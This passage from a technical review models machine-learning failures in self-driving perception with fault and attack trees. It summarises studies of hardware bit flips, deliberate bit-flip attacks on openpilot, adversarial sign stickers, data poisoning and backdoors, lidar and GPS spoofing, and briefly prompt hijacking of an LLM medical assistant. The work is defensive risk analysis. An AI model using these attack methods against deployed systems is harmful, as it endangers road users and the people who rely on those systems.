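Budgets of this kind also exist for cars. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) starts from an upper limit on the probability of a collision, divides it into limits for narrower cases, and then looks for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions of each element. Both methods specify how good a component has to be, but they don't establish whether a real detector is that good.

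### Accidental bit flips

Hardware faults are the one cause of a learned component's errors that has a genuine failure rate. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, measured it for six image classifiers on a small, low-power AI chip. They put the chips in a beam of neutrons that imitates natural radiation at a much higher intensity, for more than 266 hours in total. By their own figures this corresponds to about 29 million years of natural exposure. (They print 258 billion years, which is the right number of hours.)

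The largest standard model in the test had a failure rate five times that of its smaller version, so the rate depends on both the chip and the model. Coelho and colleagues also distinguish tolerable errors, which change the model's scores but not its answer, from critical errors, which change the answer. Only critical errors belong under the event "the detector misses the object".

Google ran a similar proton test on a much larger chip because it is considering data centres in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates one silent error, meaning a wrong result without any warning, per roughly 3 million uses of a model, assuming one use per second. The underlying rate is about nine errors a year, so a chip that ran the model ten times a second would have a tenth of the error rate per use but the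 same failure rate per year.

The harm a bit flip does depends on where it occurs. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, injected 50,000 random single bit flips into standard object detectors. In the worst cases, one flip made a detector lose about 90% of the objects it had correctly found in an image, or report more than 100 that did not exist. When they simulated a permanently stuck bit on a video sequence of 126 images, up to 64% of the correct detections disappeared and stayed missing from one image to the next. A system that waits for several images before it reacts can tolerate a momentary error, but not one that persists across those images.

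### Deliberate bit flips

Attackers, as well as radiation, can flip bits in a model. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one user's program can flip bits in another user's model when the two users share a graphics processor. The paper tested four different flips on five well-known image classifiers. In the worst of 50 attempts on each model, two of the flips cut average accuracy from 71% to below 0.1%, and the other two had almost no effect.

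Lin and colleagues found only eight bits that the attack could flip on the vulnerable processor, and none on two other processor models. They also assumed that error correction was off. Turning it on would correct single flips but would slow machine learning programs by 3% to 10%.

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares random bit flips with chosen ones in the same system. The experiments ran in a driving simulator and used the neural network from openpilot, a driver assistance product whose code is public. Each fault flipped two bits, an error that standard error correction can detect but not repair. The table gives the share of simulated drives with each outcome.

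| Bits | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Chosen | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

Random bit flips made almost no difference, while two well-chosen flips caused a collision in most drives. The network has about 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so a random test will almost never hit a dangerous pair, but an attacker with a copy of the network can search for one. The effect is the same as when an attacker waits for low sun, except that the condition *c* is the position of the flips. Choosing when to flip the bits seems to add little, but the "random" moments all came from a part of the drive when the car was moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead.

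These collision rates are for an attacker who can flip any two bits. Lin and colleagues' attacker could flip only a few bits, in positions the hardware determined. Zhao and colleagues injected their faults into a simulation, so their results show how much damage a chosen flip would do, but not how hard it would be to cause. In a tree, the radiation leaf should get a failure rate multiplied by the small share of flips that matter, and the attack leaf should get a cost and a separate probability that the attacker can flip a useful bit at all.

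Hardware faults can also occur during training, which makes the distinction between a fault and a weakness less clear. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training a language model to silent errors in its hardware. Those errors were noticed, but *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that others can stay hidden and still make the finished model worse. It adds that the largest errors are not always the most harmful, because some fade as training continues while smaller ones push later updates in the wrong direction. The faulty chip may no longer be in use by the time the model is in a car. In the road sign example, such a fault would appear beside the mistaken and poisoned labels as a third way for the model to become weak at recognising covered signs.

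## Attack trees for machine learning and the side effects of countermeasures

An analyst who includes a stop-sign sticker attack in an attack tree needs two numbers, one much less reliable than the other. A laboratory can measure how often the stickers fool the classifier. But the analyst has to judge how likely someone is to get hold of the model, design the stickers and reach the sign, as with most attack steps. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) uses a separate kind of node for each number.

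### Measured errors and judged attack steps

Scenarios, such as putting adversarial stickers on the sign, are near the bottom of their tree. Each scenario has two lists below it. One contains published methods for making adversarial examples that suit the scenario. The other contains the ordinary attack steps, which in this example are getting information about the model and attaching the stickers. A scenario succeeds if at least one method fools the classifier and every ordinary step succeeds.

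The attack probability comes from a bottom-up calculation:

1. Each method gets its error rate, measured on test images, times a factor for how easy the method is to use. The factor is 0.9 for a method in a public software library and 0.7 for one that the attacker has to program.
2. The list of methods gets the highest of these values, on the assumption that the attacker uses the best method.
3. Each ordinary step gets a probability, and their list gets the product.
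4. The scenario gets the product of its two lists.
5. The nodes above sort the scenarios by type, for example into physical and digital attacks. Each branch has a weight *w* for how often attackers use it, and the node gets the weighted sum of its branches:

$$P = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

Suppose a sticker method fools the classifier on 35 of 50 images and the attacker has to program it. Its value is 35/50 × 0.7 = 0.49, where 0.7 is the factor for having to program the method. If the attacker obtains the model with probability 0.05 and manages to attach the stickers with probability 0.1, the scenario's value is 0.49 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00245. With a weight of 0.1, the scenario adds 0.000245 to the node above.

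The tree also gives the smallest number of queries an outsider needs. In a query attack, an attacker who can't see inside the model sends it many slightly different inputs and watches the outputs. The attacker can instead train a similar model, called a proxy, on similar data and attack that, because inputs that fool one model often fool the other. Training a proxy still takes some queries to find out what answers the real model can give. The calculation adds up the queries within a scenario and takes the minimum across methods and scenarios. It leaves out attackers with full knowledge of the model, who need no queries.

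To build the tree, the analyst starts with a table of published methods. Its columns show whether a method works physically or digitally, whether it makes a separate alteration for each input, whether it needs one step or many, and how much the attacker must know about the model. The analyst then writes scenarios until every method belongs to at least one, turns each scenario into a path with one node per attribute, and merges the opening nodes that paths share. A security analyst can do this without knowing the machine learning literature, but the tree will cover only the methods in the table.

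### Testing the defenses

Yamaguchi and Aoki tried the method on three image classifiers, for road signs, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and clothing. They ran 13 attack methods on test sets of 50 images, and used their judgement to set the probabilities of the ordinary steps between 0.01 and 0.1. The road sign tree has 68 nodes, an attack probability of 0.0000539 and a minimum of 215 queries. The attack probability for the clothing classifier is 0.00105.

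These totals are mainly useful for comparing defenses, provided that the judgements behind them stay the same. They are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in the world. The SimBA method has a value of 0.56 at its own node with 100 queries, over 500 times the total for the clothing classifier. Judged probabilities and weights account for the difference.

The two researchers compared several defenses for the clothing classifier. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked inputs to make it harder to fool. A query limit blocks any account that sends more queries than the tree's minimum, here 50. Because the limit removes every query attack, the last two columns of the table split the published totals by subtraction.

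| Defense | All attacks | Query attacks | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00105 | 0.00102 | 0.0000279 |
| Adversarial training | 0.00158 | 0.00157 | 0.0000131 |
| Query limit | 0.0000279 | 0 | 0.0000279 |
| Both | 0.0000131 | 0 | 0.0000131 |

Adversarial training stopped attackers with full knowledge of the model and reduced the error rates of most proxy attacks to zero, so the last column falls by about half. But one query method fooled the adversarially trained model more often than the original model. Query attacks made up 97% of the original total, so an increase of about half in that column outweighs the reductions elsewhere. When the limit removes the query attacks, only the benefit of adversarial training remains, and the two defenses together reduce the total by a factor of 80.

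The split agrees with another of their results. Halving the attacker's chance of getting query access should halve the query column and leave the other nearly unchanged, for a total of about 0.00054, and they report 0.000538. The small test set is a bigger worry, because a single image changes an error rate by two percentage points. SimBA's 0.56 corresponds to 31 of the 50 images. If SimBA is the method that improved, an increase of half would mean about 16 more images, too many to attribute to sampling error. Yamaguchi and Aoki do not explain why the method improved.

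### Attackers who cannot change their minds

The attacker in this tree picks the best method within a scenario but never switches to a better branch. For the clothing classifier, the weights are 0.6 for query attacks, 0.3 for proxy attacks and 0.1 for attacks with full knowledge (in parts of the tree without query attacks, the proxy weight is 0.9). These weights stay the same after the query limit makes query attacks impossible, so the result for the limit includes many attackers who keep trying query attacks and always fail.

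A simplified tree with only these three branches shows how much this matters. Suppose the success probabilities are 0.0017 for query attacks, 0.00009 for proxy attacks and 0.00001 for attacks with full knowledge. These numbers are invented, but their weighted sum is about 0.00105 without the limit and 0.000028 with it, close to the published totals. An attacker who is free to choose the branch succeeds with probability 0.0017 without the limit and 0.00009 with it. The limit is still a good defense, but it reduces the probability of success by a factor of about 19 instead of 37, and the remaining risk is about three times the weighted sum.

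Fixed weights would suit a population of attackers who each know only one technique. If attackers can choose between techniques, the nodes near the root should take the maximum, as the lists of methods already do. The weighted sum can also fall when the analyst discovers a new kind of attack, even though the attacker has gained an option. This happens when the new attack is harder than average, because the new branch needs a weight and the other weights must shrink to make room for it.

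Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, build attack-defense trees for a medical assistant that uses a large language model. Each leaf has an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating software flaws. Every OR gate takes the highest score among its inputs, and an AND gate takes the lowest. An attacker can gain control of the assistant's prompts in five ways, of which the easiest, hijacking a user's computer, scores 3.89. Better protection for computers lowers this to 2.22. Hijacking a user's account, which scores 2.84, is then the easiest way, so the score for the whole path falls only to 2.84.

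Another of Nagaraja and Bahsi's rules bases the difficulty of the next step on whether most of the ways in are complex, and it counts a tie as complex. In one of their examples, the defender hardens one of two easy ways in. The resulting tie lowers the score of the next step from 2.84 to 1.62, although the attacker can still use the other easy way in. They call this treatment of ties conservative, but it makes the system look safer than it is.

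### A branch for data poisoning

Yamaguchi and Aoki leave attacks other than evasion to future work. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey of data poisoning, distinguishes three kinds of poisoning that could go under an OR gate: indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors. A backdoor makes the model err only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small pattern. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) gives the example of a backdoor in a filter that blocks inappropriate advertisements. The attacker must both tamper with the training data and be able to submit an advertisement that contains the trigger, so these two conditions belong under an AND gate.

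For a road sign detector, let *t* mean that the attacker can alter training images, *r* that the company retrains the model on them, and *s* that the attacker can put the trigger on a sign. The company can check its data for suspicious images (*c*), but the altered images may pass the check (*x*). The backdoor works if

$$p = t \land r \land s \land \lnot(c \land \lnot x)$$

The minimal cut set is {*t*, *r*, *s*} without the check and {*t*, *r*, *s*, *x*} with it. The branch for indiscriminate poisoning is the same except that it omits *s*, because that attack also makes the model worse on ordinary images.

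The analyst can divide *t* further. For example, an attacker may take control of the connection that carries the data, as *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* points out. *STRIDE AI*, a set of university slides, has a small threat tree for this kind of tampering, whose causes include unauthenticated connections and stolen credentials. *FRAME* (2025) has a table of what each poisoning attack requires, such as access to labels or feedback during training. This table could replace the table of evasion methods.

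In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi include a poisoning branch in the attack tree for their medical assistant. The branch uses an AND gate, so poisoning requires access to the training data, scheduled retraining and weak filtering. They rate the likelihood of model tampering, which includes poisoning, at 2 to 3 out of 5, depending on whether the attacker is an insider. Their paper with the exploitability scores lists the same three conditions joined by "or". The AND gate is the better choice, because with "or", regular retraining alone would make poisoning look easy, even if no outsider had access to the data.

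Assigning numbers to the leaves is harder. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners, and 6.6% reported that a third party could access their training data. Only 4.7% reported that a third party could access both their training and test data, which a backdoor attack requires. But a company can check who has access to its own data, so industry averages are of little use to it.

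The amount of data that an attacker has to alter also varies widely. About two thirds of the 32 attack papers covered by the survey altered 10% to 30% of the training data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that 1% is enough for a backdoor in a recommender system, and 0.005% in some other settings. In a set of 100,000 images, 10% to 30% is 10,000 to 30,000 images, and 0.005% is five. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring these risks, uses four values for the attacker's effort because no single value can represent it.

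*Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists data validation, anomaly detection and training methods that tolerate bad examples among the defenses against poisoning. Adversarial training in its usual form belongs on the evasion branch. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) finds that it does not adequately protect against wrong labels, and proposes a version in which a simulated attacker keeps flipping the labels of the most influential training examples while the model learns.

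A crude defense against poisoned training data can do more harm than the attack. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested five machine learning programs that classify network traffic from connected devices. Its defense adds examples with flipped labels to every batch of training data. On unpoisoned data, the defense lowered accuracy in four of the five programs, in one case from 0.936 to 0.112, probably because the program saw clean examples alongside contradictory copies. Without the defense, three of the programs scored 0.942, which is no better than always guessing the more common class.

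Checking training data can also have a side effect. A filter that removes unusual images may remove legitimate pictures of pedestrians at night and so make the model worse at recognizing them, a weakness that a fault tree would list as accidental.

### What adversarial training costs on normal inputs

Even properly designed adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on inputs that nobody has attacked. One explanation in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) is that models rely on patterns that help with ordinary classification but change easily when the input is slightly altered. A model that learns to ignore these patterns is harder to fool but loses useful information. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, cites the image classifier ResNet-50, whose accuracy on normal images fell from 75.8% to 65.8% in its robust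 version.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many inputs are attacked. Suppose adversarial training raises the error rate on normal inputs from 0.010 to 0.015 and lowers it on attacked inputs from 0.9 to 0.5. If *q* is the share of inputs that are attacked, the defense reduces the total number of errors when

$$0.015(1-q) + 0.5q < 0.010(1-q) + 0.9q$$

This simplifies to *q* > 0.005/0.405, or about 1.2%. For a road sign detector, the defense would reduce total errors only if attackers tampered with more than one sign in 81. In general, if *c* is the increase in normal errors and *b* is the reduction in errors under attack, the break-even value of *q* is *c*/(*c* + *b*).

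*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides measured values for this formula. It compares the normal accuracy of 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with that of undefended models of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages for four standard tests, two of which use the same images with different limits on the attack. The break-even shares assume that an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong. This favors the defense, so the real shares would be at least as high.

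| Test images and attack | Normal accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 3.5 | 76.4% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the change to each pixel | 7.6 | 53.4% | 12% |
| ImageNet, limit on the change to each pixel | 8.5 | 46.7% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, limit on the change to each pixel | 17.5 | 32.1% | 35% |

The losses and the break-even shares are much larger than in the invented example, and they vary between models. The most robust model in the first row is compared with a smaller undefended network, because nobody has published a result for an undefended network of the same size. The robust model scores 0.17 points higher on normal images, but because the networks differ in size, this doesn't show that the defense causes no loss. About half of Bunzel's comparisons use such substitutes. With exact matches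 only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points.

These calculations count all errors equally, although an attacker will choose the errors that do the most harm. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even share in the invented example falls from 1.2% to about 0.12%. An operator who can justify this factor of ten only has to judge whether the true share is above or below 0.12%, which is easier than estimating the share itself.

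The share of attacked inputs can also depend on the defense. Suppose attackers target 2% of inputs when the model is undefended but only 0.5% once it is harder to fool. An operator who measures 0.5% and applies the break-even rule will conclude that the defense isn't worth having. But if the operator removes it, the attack rate returns to 2%, and the error rate rises from 1.7% to 2.8%. A correct comparison uses separate attack rates for the defended and undefended models.

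### Both effects in one tree

An attack-defense tree normally shows adversarial training only as something that blocks attacks. In such a tree, the defense can never increase the probability of an error. To include the harm, the analyst adds a leaf *e* for the extra errors on normal inputs, which matters only when the defense *d* is on. With *n* for the original errors, *a* for an attack, *u* for an alteration that fools both versions of the model, and *v* for one that fools only the undefended version, the detector errs if

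$$f = n \lor (d \land e) \lor \big(a \land (u \lor (v \land \lnot d))\big)$$

The NOT gate causes no problems if the analyst fixes *d* before looking for cut sets, as in an attack-fault-defense tree. The tree reproduces the error rates from the invented example if *n* has a probability of 0.01, *e* about 0.005, *u* 0.5 and *v* 0.8, and all four are independent.

| Adversarial training | Minimal cut sets | Error rate if 1% of inputs are attacked | If 2% are attacked |
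|---|---|---|---|
| Off | {*n*}, {*a*, *u*}, {*a*, *v*} | 0.0189 | 0.0278 |
| On | {*n*}, {*e*}, {*a*, *u*} | 0.0199 | 0.0249 |

The defense replaces a cut set that requires an attacker with one that can occur without an attacker. The defense's break-even share is 1.25%, slightly above the earlier 1.2%, because the tree also accounts for ordinary mistakes on attacked images.

Other side effects belong under a different top event. Suppose a car has an input filter that rejects suspicious camera images, and the car brakes as a precaution when an image is rejected. The filter removes cut sets from the tree for missing a pedestrian but adds a false alarm to the tree for braking without a reason. If the filter wrongly rejects one image in 1,000 and the camera takes 20 a second, there will be a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. To avoid braking that often, the car would have to wait for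 several rejections in a row. Waiting for even one more image takes 0.05 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels another 1.25 metres, so delay needs its own leaf in the tree for missing a pedestrian. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention such delays as a drawback of the most demanding defenses but do not measure them.

The filter's leaf should appear in both trees, so that switching it on changes both results. The braking tree also needs an attack step, because someone who can't hide a pedestrian from the detector may still be able to make the filter reject an image. The query limit on the clothing classifier has a similar problem because it blocks an account after 50 queries, so a shop with 51 photographs to classify would lose access without attacking anything. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defenses against one risk to a model affect other risks, could help analysts find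 some of these effects, but the risks it lists don't include customers losing access.

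## Driving perception and sensor spoofing

Self-driving cars typically use both cameras and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Fusion software combines their data into one list of objects, so each sensor can compensate for the other's errors. A joint tree can show how much of this protection remains when an attacker spoofs a sensor by feeding it false signals.

### A tree for a missed obstacle

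Let the top event be "the vehicle does not brake for an obstacle". The table gives the leaves of a small tree for it.

| Intermediate event | Accidents | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses the obstacle | Broken or dirty lens (*c*~1~), missed detection (*c*~2~) | Altered object (*c*~3~) |
| The lidar misses the obstacle | Lidar fault (*l*~1~), missed detection (*l*~2~) | Spoofed lidar returns (*l*~3~) |
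| Both miss it for the same reason | Bad weather or glare (*w*) | Object that fools both (*o*) |
| Fusion discards a correct detection | Fusion error (*u*) | |
| The car misjudges its own position and ignores the obstacle | Positioning error (*e*) | False position signal (*g*) |

The last row applies to cars that ignore objects which their map places off the road. If such a car is wrong about where it is, it may ignore something directly in front of it. An AND gate joins the first two rows, and an OR gate joins the result to the other three:

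$$f = \big((c_1 \lor c_2 \lor c_3) \land (l_1 \lor l_2 \lor l_3)\big) \lor w \lor o \lor u \lor e \lor g$$

There are 14 minimal cut sets. Seven contain only accidents, three contain only attack steps, and four combine the two, such as an altered object that the camera misses while the lidar is out of alignment. Five of the 14 are single points of failure, even though the car has two sensors. (The tree leaves out the brakes and the software that plans the car's path, which would add more.)

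### What the second sensor is worth

Suppose that accidents make each sensor miss one obstacle in 100, independently of the other. All numbers in this example are invented. The AND gate gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^−4^ that both sensors miss an obstacle. Suppose also that the car meets an attack in one of every 1,000 encounters with an obstacle, and that the attack blinds both sensors half the time. This adds 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^−4^, for a total of about 6 × 10^−4^.

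A third sensor that also misses one obstacle in 100 would reduce the accidental part of the total to 10^−6^. But if the attack blinds the third sensor too, the total falls only to about 5 × 10^−4^. If the attack can't reach it, the total falls to about 6 × 10^−6^, because the attack then succeeds only when the third sensor misses the obstacle by accident. So against an attacker, the number of sensors matters less than whether one attack can reach them all.

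The attack blinds each sensor in one encounter out of 2,000. An analyst who entered this figure for the camera and the lidar as independent leaves would calculate a joint probability of 2.5 × 10^−7^, which is 2,000 times too low.

The rate of one attack per 1,000 encounters is a guess, and it is surely far too high for most cars. At one per million, attacks would add only 5 × 10^−7^ to the probability that the car fails to brake, and accidental faults would cause nearly all such failures. Attacks and accidental faults contribute equally at one attack per 5,000 encounters. Whatever the attack rate, the car fails to brake in half of the encounters with an attack and in one of 10,000 without.

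Bad weather can weaken the protection the AND gate represents, even without an attacker. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain, where each sensor misses 10% of obstacles, and each misses about 0.53% the rest of the time. Each sensor still misses one obstacle in 100 on average, but the probability that both miss is 0.05 × 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.0053² ≈ 5.3 × 10^−4^, over five times the original figure.

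The AND gate also assumes that the car brakes if either sensor reports an obstacle. That rule makes the car brake for phantoms, since fooling one sensor is enough. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, describe the opposite rule, under which fusion rejects a lidar object as noise if the camera sees nothing there. If each sensor reports a phantom in one encounter out of 1,000, the two rules compare as follows:

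| The car brakes if | Missed obstacle | Phantom obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Both sensors report it | 0.0199 | 0.000001 |

As with the locked door, one setting has opposite effects on two hazards. Real fusion software weighs the evidence and falls somewhere between the two rules, so the analyst has to find out how it behaves before drawing the gate.

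### Fusion with a faulty sensor

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They simulated 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault, each in 100 traffic scenarios. The simulated car drove every scenario with and without the fault, and they counted only the scenarios it drove safely without the fault. For some of the faults, the table gives the average number of scenarios in which the fault led to a safety violation.

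| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor moved out of place | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain (for the lidar, rain or snow) | 10.2 | 85.8 |
| Too much light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Even the mildest lidar fault, noise from the sensor's internal circuits, caused more violations (51) than the worst camera fault, a broken lens (34.2). The lidar comes close to being a single point of failure in Apollo, whereas modeling fusion as an AND gate would imply that a lidar fault is harmless as long as the camera works. Tian and colleagues attribute the lidar's effect to wrong distances from a tilted sensor, which the camera can't correct because its images contain no depth. So the lidar branch needs one leaf for a sensor that reports nothing and another for a sensor that reports wrong data.

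These counts are not failure rates, because a search algorithm looked for the most harmful version of each fault, and the violations include speeding, running a red light and blocking other traffic as well as collisions. But even a small departure from the AND gate matters. If fusion wrongly follows the lidar in only 5% of the cases where the lidar misses an obstacle and the camera detects it, this adds 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 5 × 10^−4^, as much as the invented attack.

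Strong light is good evidence for the leaf *w*, because it overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar at the same time. Tian and colleagues also reproduced five of the faults on a real vehicle running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of people and cars. They reran scenarios that had gone wrong in simulation. On average, 92% went wrong again with strong light on both sensors, about 80% with a tilted or displaced lidar, and about 60% with a partly covered or dirty lens. The percentages show that the simulation was realistic, but they don't measure how often such faults cause problems on the road.

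### Evidence for the attack steps

Most tests on commercial cars involve road signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks from academic papers on the sign recognition systems of production vehicles. Of 30 test combinations, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. An analyst who entered 0.0667 as the probability of success for every car model would overstate the risk for most of them and greatly understate it for the vulnerable ones, which an attacker would target if they could identify them.

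*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a newer attack that did much better. Researchers drove cars from leading brands past an altered object ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. In 97% of the drives, the car displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h or a warning about children crossing. This is strong evidence that attacks on learned perception can work outside the laboratory. The attack belongs under a different top event, though, because a false speed limit makes a car slow down when it shouldn't, and the test did not show that an obstacle can be hidden from the same car.

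An attack's success can also depend on lighting. *The Fluorescent Veil*, a 2024 paper on another sign attack, reports that hiding a sign from one detector worked in 92% of frames (single camera images) at 200 lux, the level of a dim room, but in only 31% at 3,000 lux, which is still darker than ordinary daylight. An attack leaf can therefore depend on the same conditions as the leaves for accidental faults. The test used a Tesla only to carry a dashcam, whose video went to the researchers' own detectors.

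Direct evidence shows that attackers can hide obstacles from lidar. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide a nearby car from the lidar of a moving vehicle. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, but the vehicle was travelling below 10 km/h and the attacker had to stay within four metres. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors, with no electronics, to make objects appear or disappear, and checked the optics in controlled real-world experiments. These effects also disrupted object detection in Autoware, an open driving system, and triggered hazardous driving.

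An attack that affects both sensors would matter most in the tree. Khan and Hasan mention a few earlier studies of single objects that interfere with several sensors, such as a 3D-printed object designed to fool both camera and lidar, but give no success rates. The leaf *o* needs no coordination between two attacks because one object would interfere with both sensors.

Their own experiment simulated coordinated attacks on both sensors to create a phantom. They added a false car or pedestrian to the image and lidar data from 400 recorded street scenes, in matching positions. The detector accepted 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall. They built no attack hardware, so the figure applies only if the attacker has already produced the right signals in both sensors, within about a tenth of a second of each other. Their detector, PointPillars, was originally designed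 for lidar data alone, and the 85.5% doesn't show how much the matching image contributed. The result is indirect evidence for the tree above because it concerns false braking, and faking agreement between sensors is harder than faking a gap in both.

*Satellite Navigation for the Age of Autonomy* (2020) reports that the equipment for producing false position signals could cost as little as $100, down from more than $50,000 less than ten years earlier. At the 2019 Geneva Motor Show, cars from several manufacturers showed their location as Buckingham, England, and the year as 2036, apparently because of spoofing. Later that year, the company Regulus Cyber staged an attack on two Tesla models and made their driver assistance system behave unsafely.

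*Drift with Devil* (2020) studied such spoofing against cars that work out their position by combining satellite signals with other sensors. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense that compares the satellite position with the car's place in its lane, which it gets from the camera and a detailed map. The defense worked in simulation and on a public dataset. In the tree, it replaces the single point of failure {*g*} with pairs such as {*g*, *c*~1~}, a false signal combined with a dirty lens. This is an improvement, but a dirty lens now affects two branches.

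### From a missed detection to a missed stop

Most of these success rates describe what a sensor or detector reported, which can be only loosely connected to what the car did, and the top event is about what the car did. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception errors that would make a simulated car crash even though the detector still scored well on standard quality measures. They found such errors for both of the planning programs they tested, across five urban and highway scenarios.

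The search first removes one vehicle at a time from the planner's input to find which ones matter, then looks for the shortest gap in detection that still causes a collision. A detector can be right about nearly everything and still miss the one critical vehicle for a second or two. The leaf "missed detection" should therefore mean that the detector loses this obstacle for long enough to prevent braking, which its average score doesn't measure.

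The same definition lowers some attack probabilities. The tracking software in Sadeghi and colleagues' system drops an object only after a second without a detection. If a lidar produces ten frames a second and an attack has an independent 80% chance of hiding an obstacle in each frame, it hides the obstacle in all ten with probability 0.8^10^ ≈ 0.11. If the attack either works for the whole second or fails completely, the probability stays at 0.8. An analyst needs to know whether a reported 80% success rate applies to each frame or to the whole second.

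Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace such effects through the whole vehicle in *SoK*. They reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and drew each attack as a graph whose nodes are errors and whose arrows show the conditions under which one error leads to another. For example, a false obstacle in the lidar data leads to hard braking only if it dominates the sensor fusion and appears close to the car. It is difficult to create a false obstacle within five metres of a car that has modern sensors. But a false vehicle farther away can also cause hard braking if it seems to move, because the car may predict that their paths will cross.

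These conditions translate easily into AND gates, so the graphs could supply the attack half of a joint tree, but they contain no random faults or probabilities. Two experts drew separate versions of each graph and then reconciled them, which was sensible because two analysts' trees can differ a lot.

### Published trees for driving functions

The most detailed joint tree for a driving function is still the cruise control tree from 2013, which has 82 minimal cut sets but no learned component. It has the same pattern as the invented example, because the car has two sources for the distance to the vehicle ahead, a radio signal and its own sensor. In Steiner and Liggesmeyer's figures, the radio value is too high with probability 0.017 and the sensor's echo time is wrong with probability 0.001, so both go wrong by accident with probability 1.7 × 10^−5^. An attacker can defeat the same redundancy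 by jamming the sensor and tampering with the radio signal, and Steiner and Liggesmeyer rate the likelihood of this combination as high.

The tyre pressure monitor in *Modeling and Analysis of Safety-Critical Cyber Physical Systems using State/Event Fault Trees*, which Kolb and colleagues class as a small example, does not either. Joint trees for lane keeping and positioning are hard to find. There may be no published tree that combines random faults with attacks on learned perception.

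Related work covers parts of the problem:

- *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares eight designs for vehicle guidance. It gives sensors a failure rate of 10^−7^ per hour and the main computers 10^−4^ for temporary faults, values chosen for illustration. It also assumes that the functions themselves contain no systematic faults, which rules out a detector that is simply bad at seeing pedestrians at night.
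- *STEAM & MoSAFE* does model errors in AI-based perception. Its tree for hazardous braking has three branches: the car loses track of an object, underestimates its own speed, or does both. The branches exclude one another, so their probabilities add up. It is a safety tree, and the attack steps would have to come from elsewhere.
- *SaSeVAL* (2021) pairs safety goals with types of attack for a car that hands control back to its driver near a construction site. This produced 23 attack descriptions, including some that encryption and authentication would not stop, such as an authenticated sender who floods the car with data.

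A recent alternative to a tree is a copula, a function that turns two separate probabilities into a joint one. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, use copulas to link hardware failures and cyberattacks in connected vehicles. For one of the five types they compare, the joint probability of two events with probabilities *u* and *v* is

$$\left(u^{-\theta} + v^{-\theta} - 1\right)^{-1/\theta}$$

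where θ measures how strongly the events depend on each other. If both probabilities are 0.01, the result is close to 10^−4^ when θ is near zero, 4.3 × 10^−4^ when θ is 0.1, and 0.005 when θ is 1. Li and colleagues prove that the joint probability rises with the dependence. They explore the effect in simulations, but an analyst with a real car would have to estimate θ from records of failures and attacks together, and few companies have those.

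### Hazards and threats side by side

The closest published work to a joint analysis of learned perception is *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), which uses tables. It examines five limitations of neural networks in driving: poor generalization to new situations, heavy demand for computing power, decisions that nobody can explain, implausible outputs, and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

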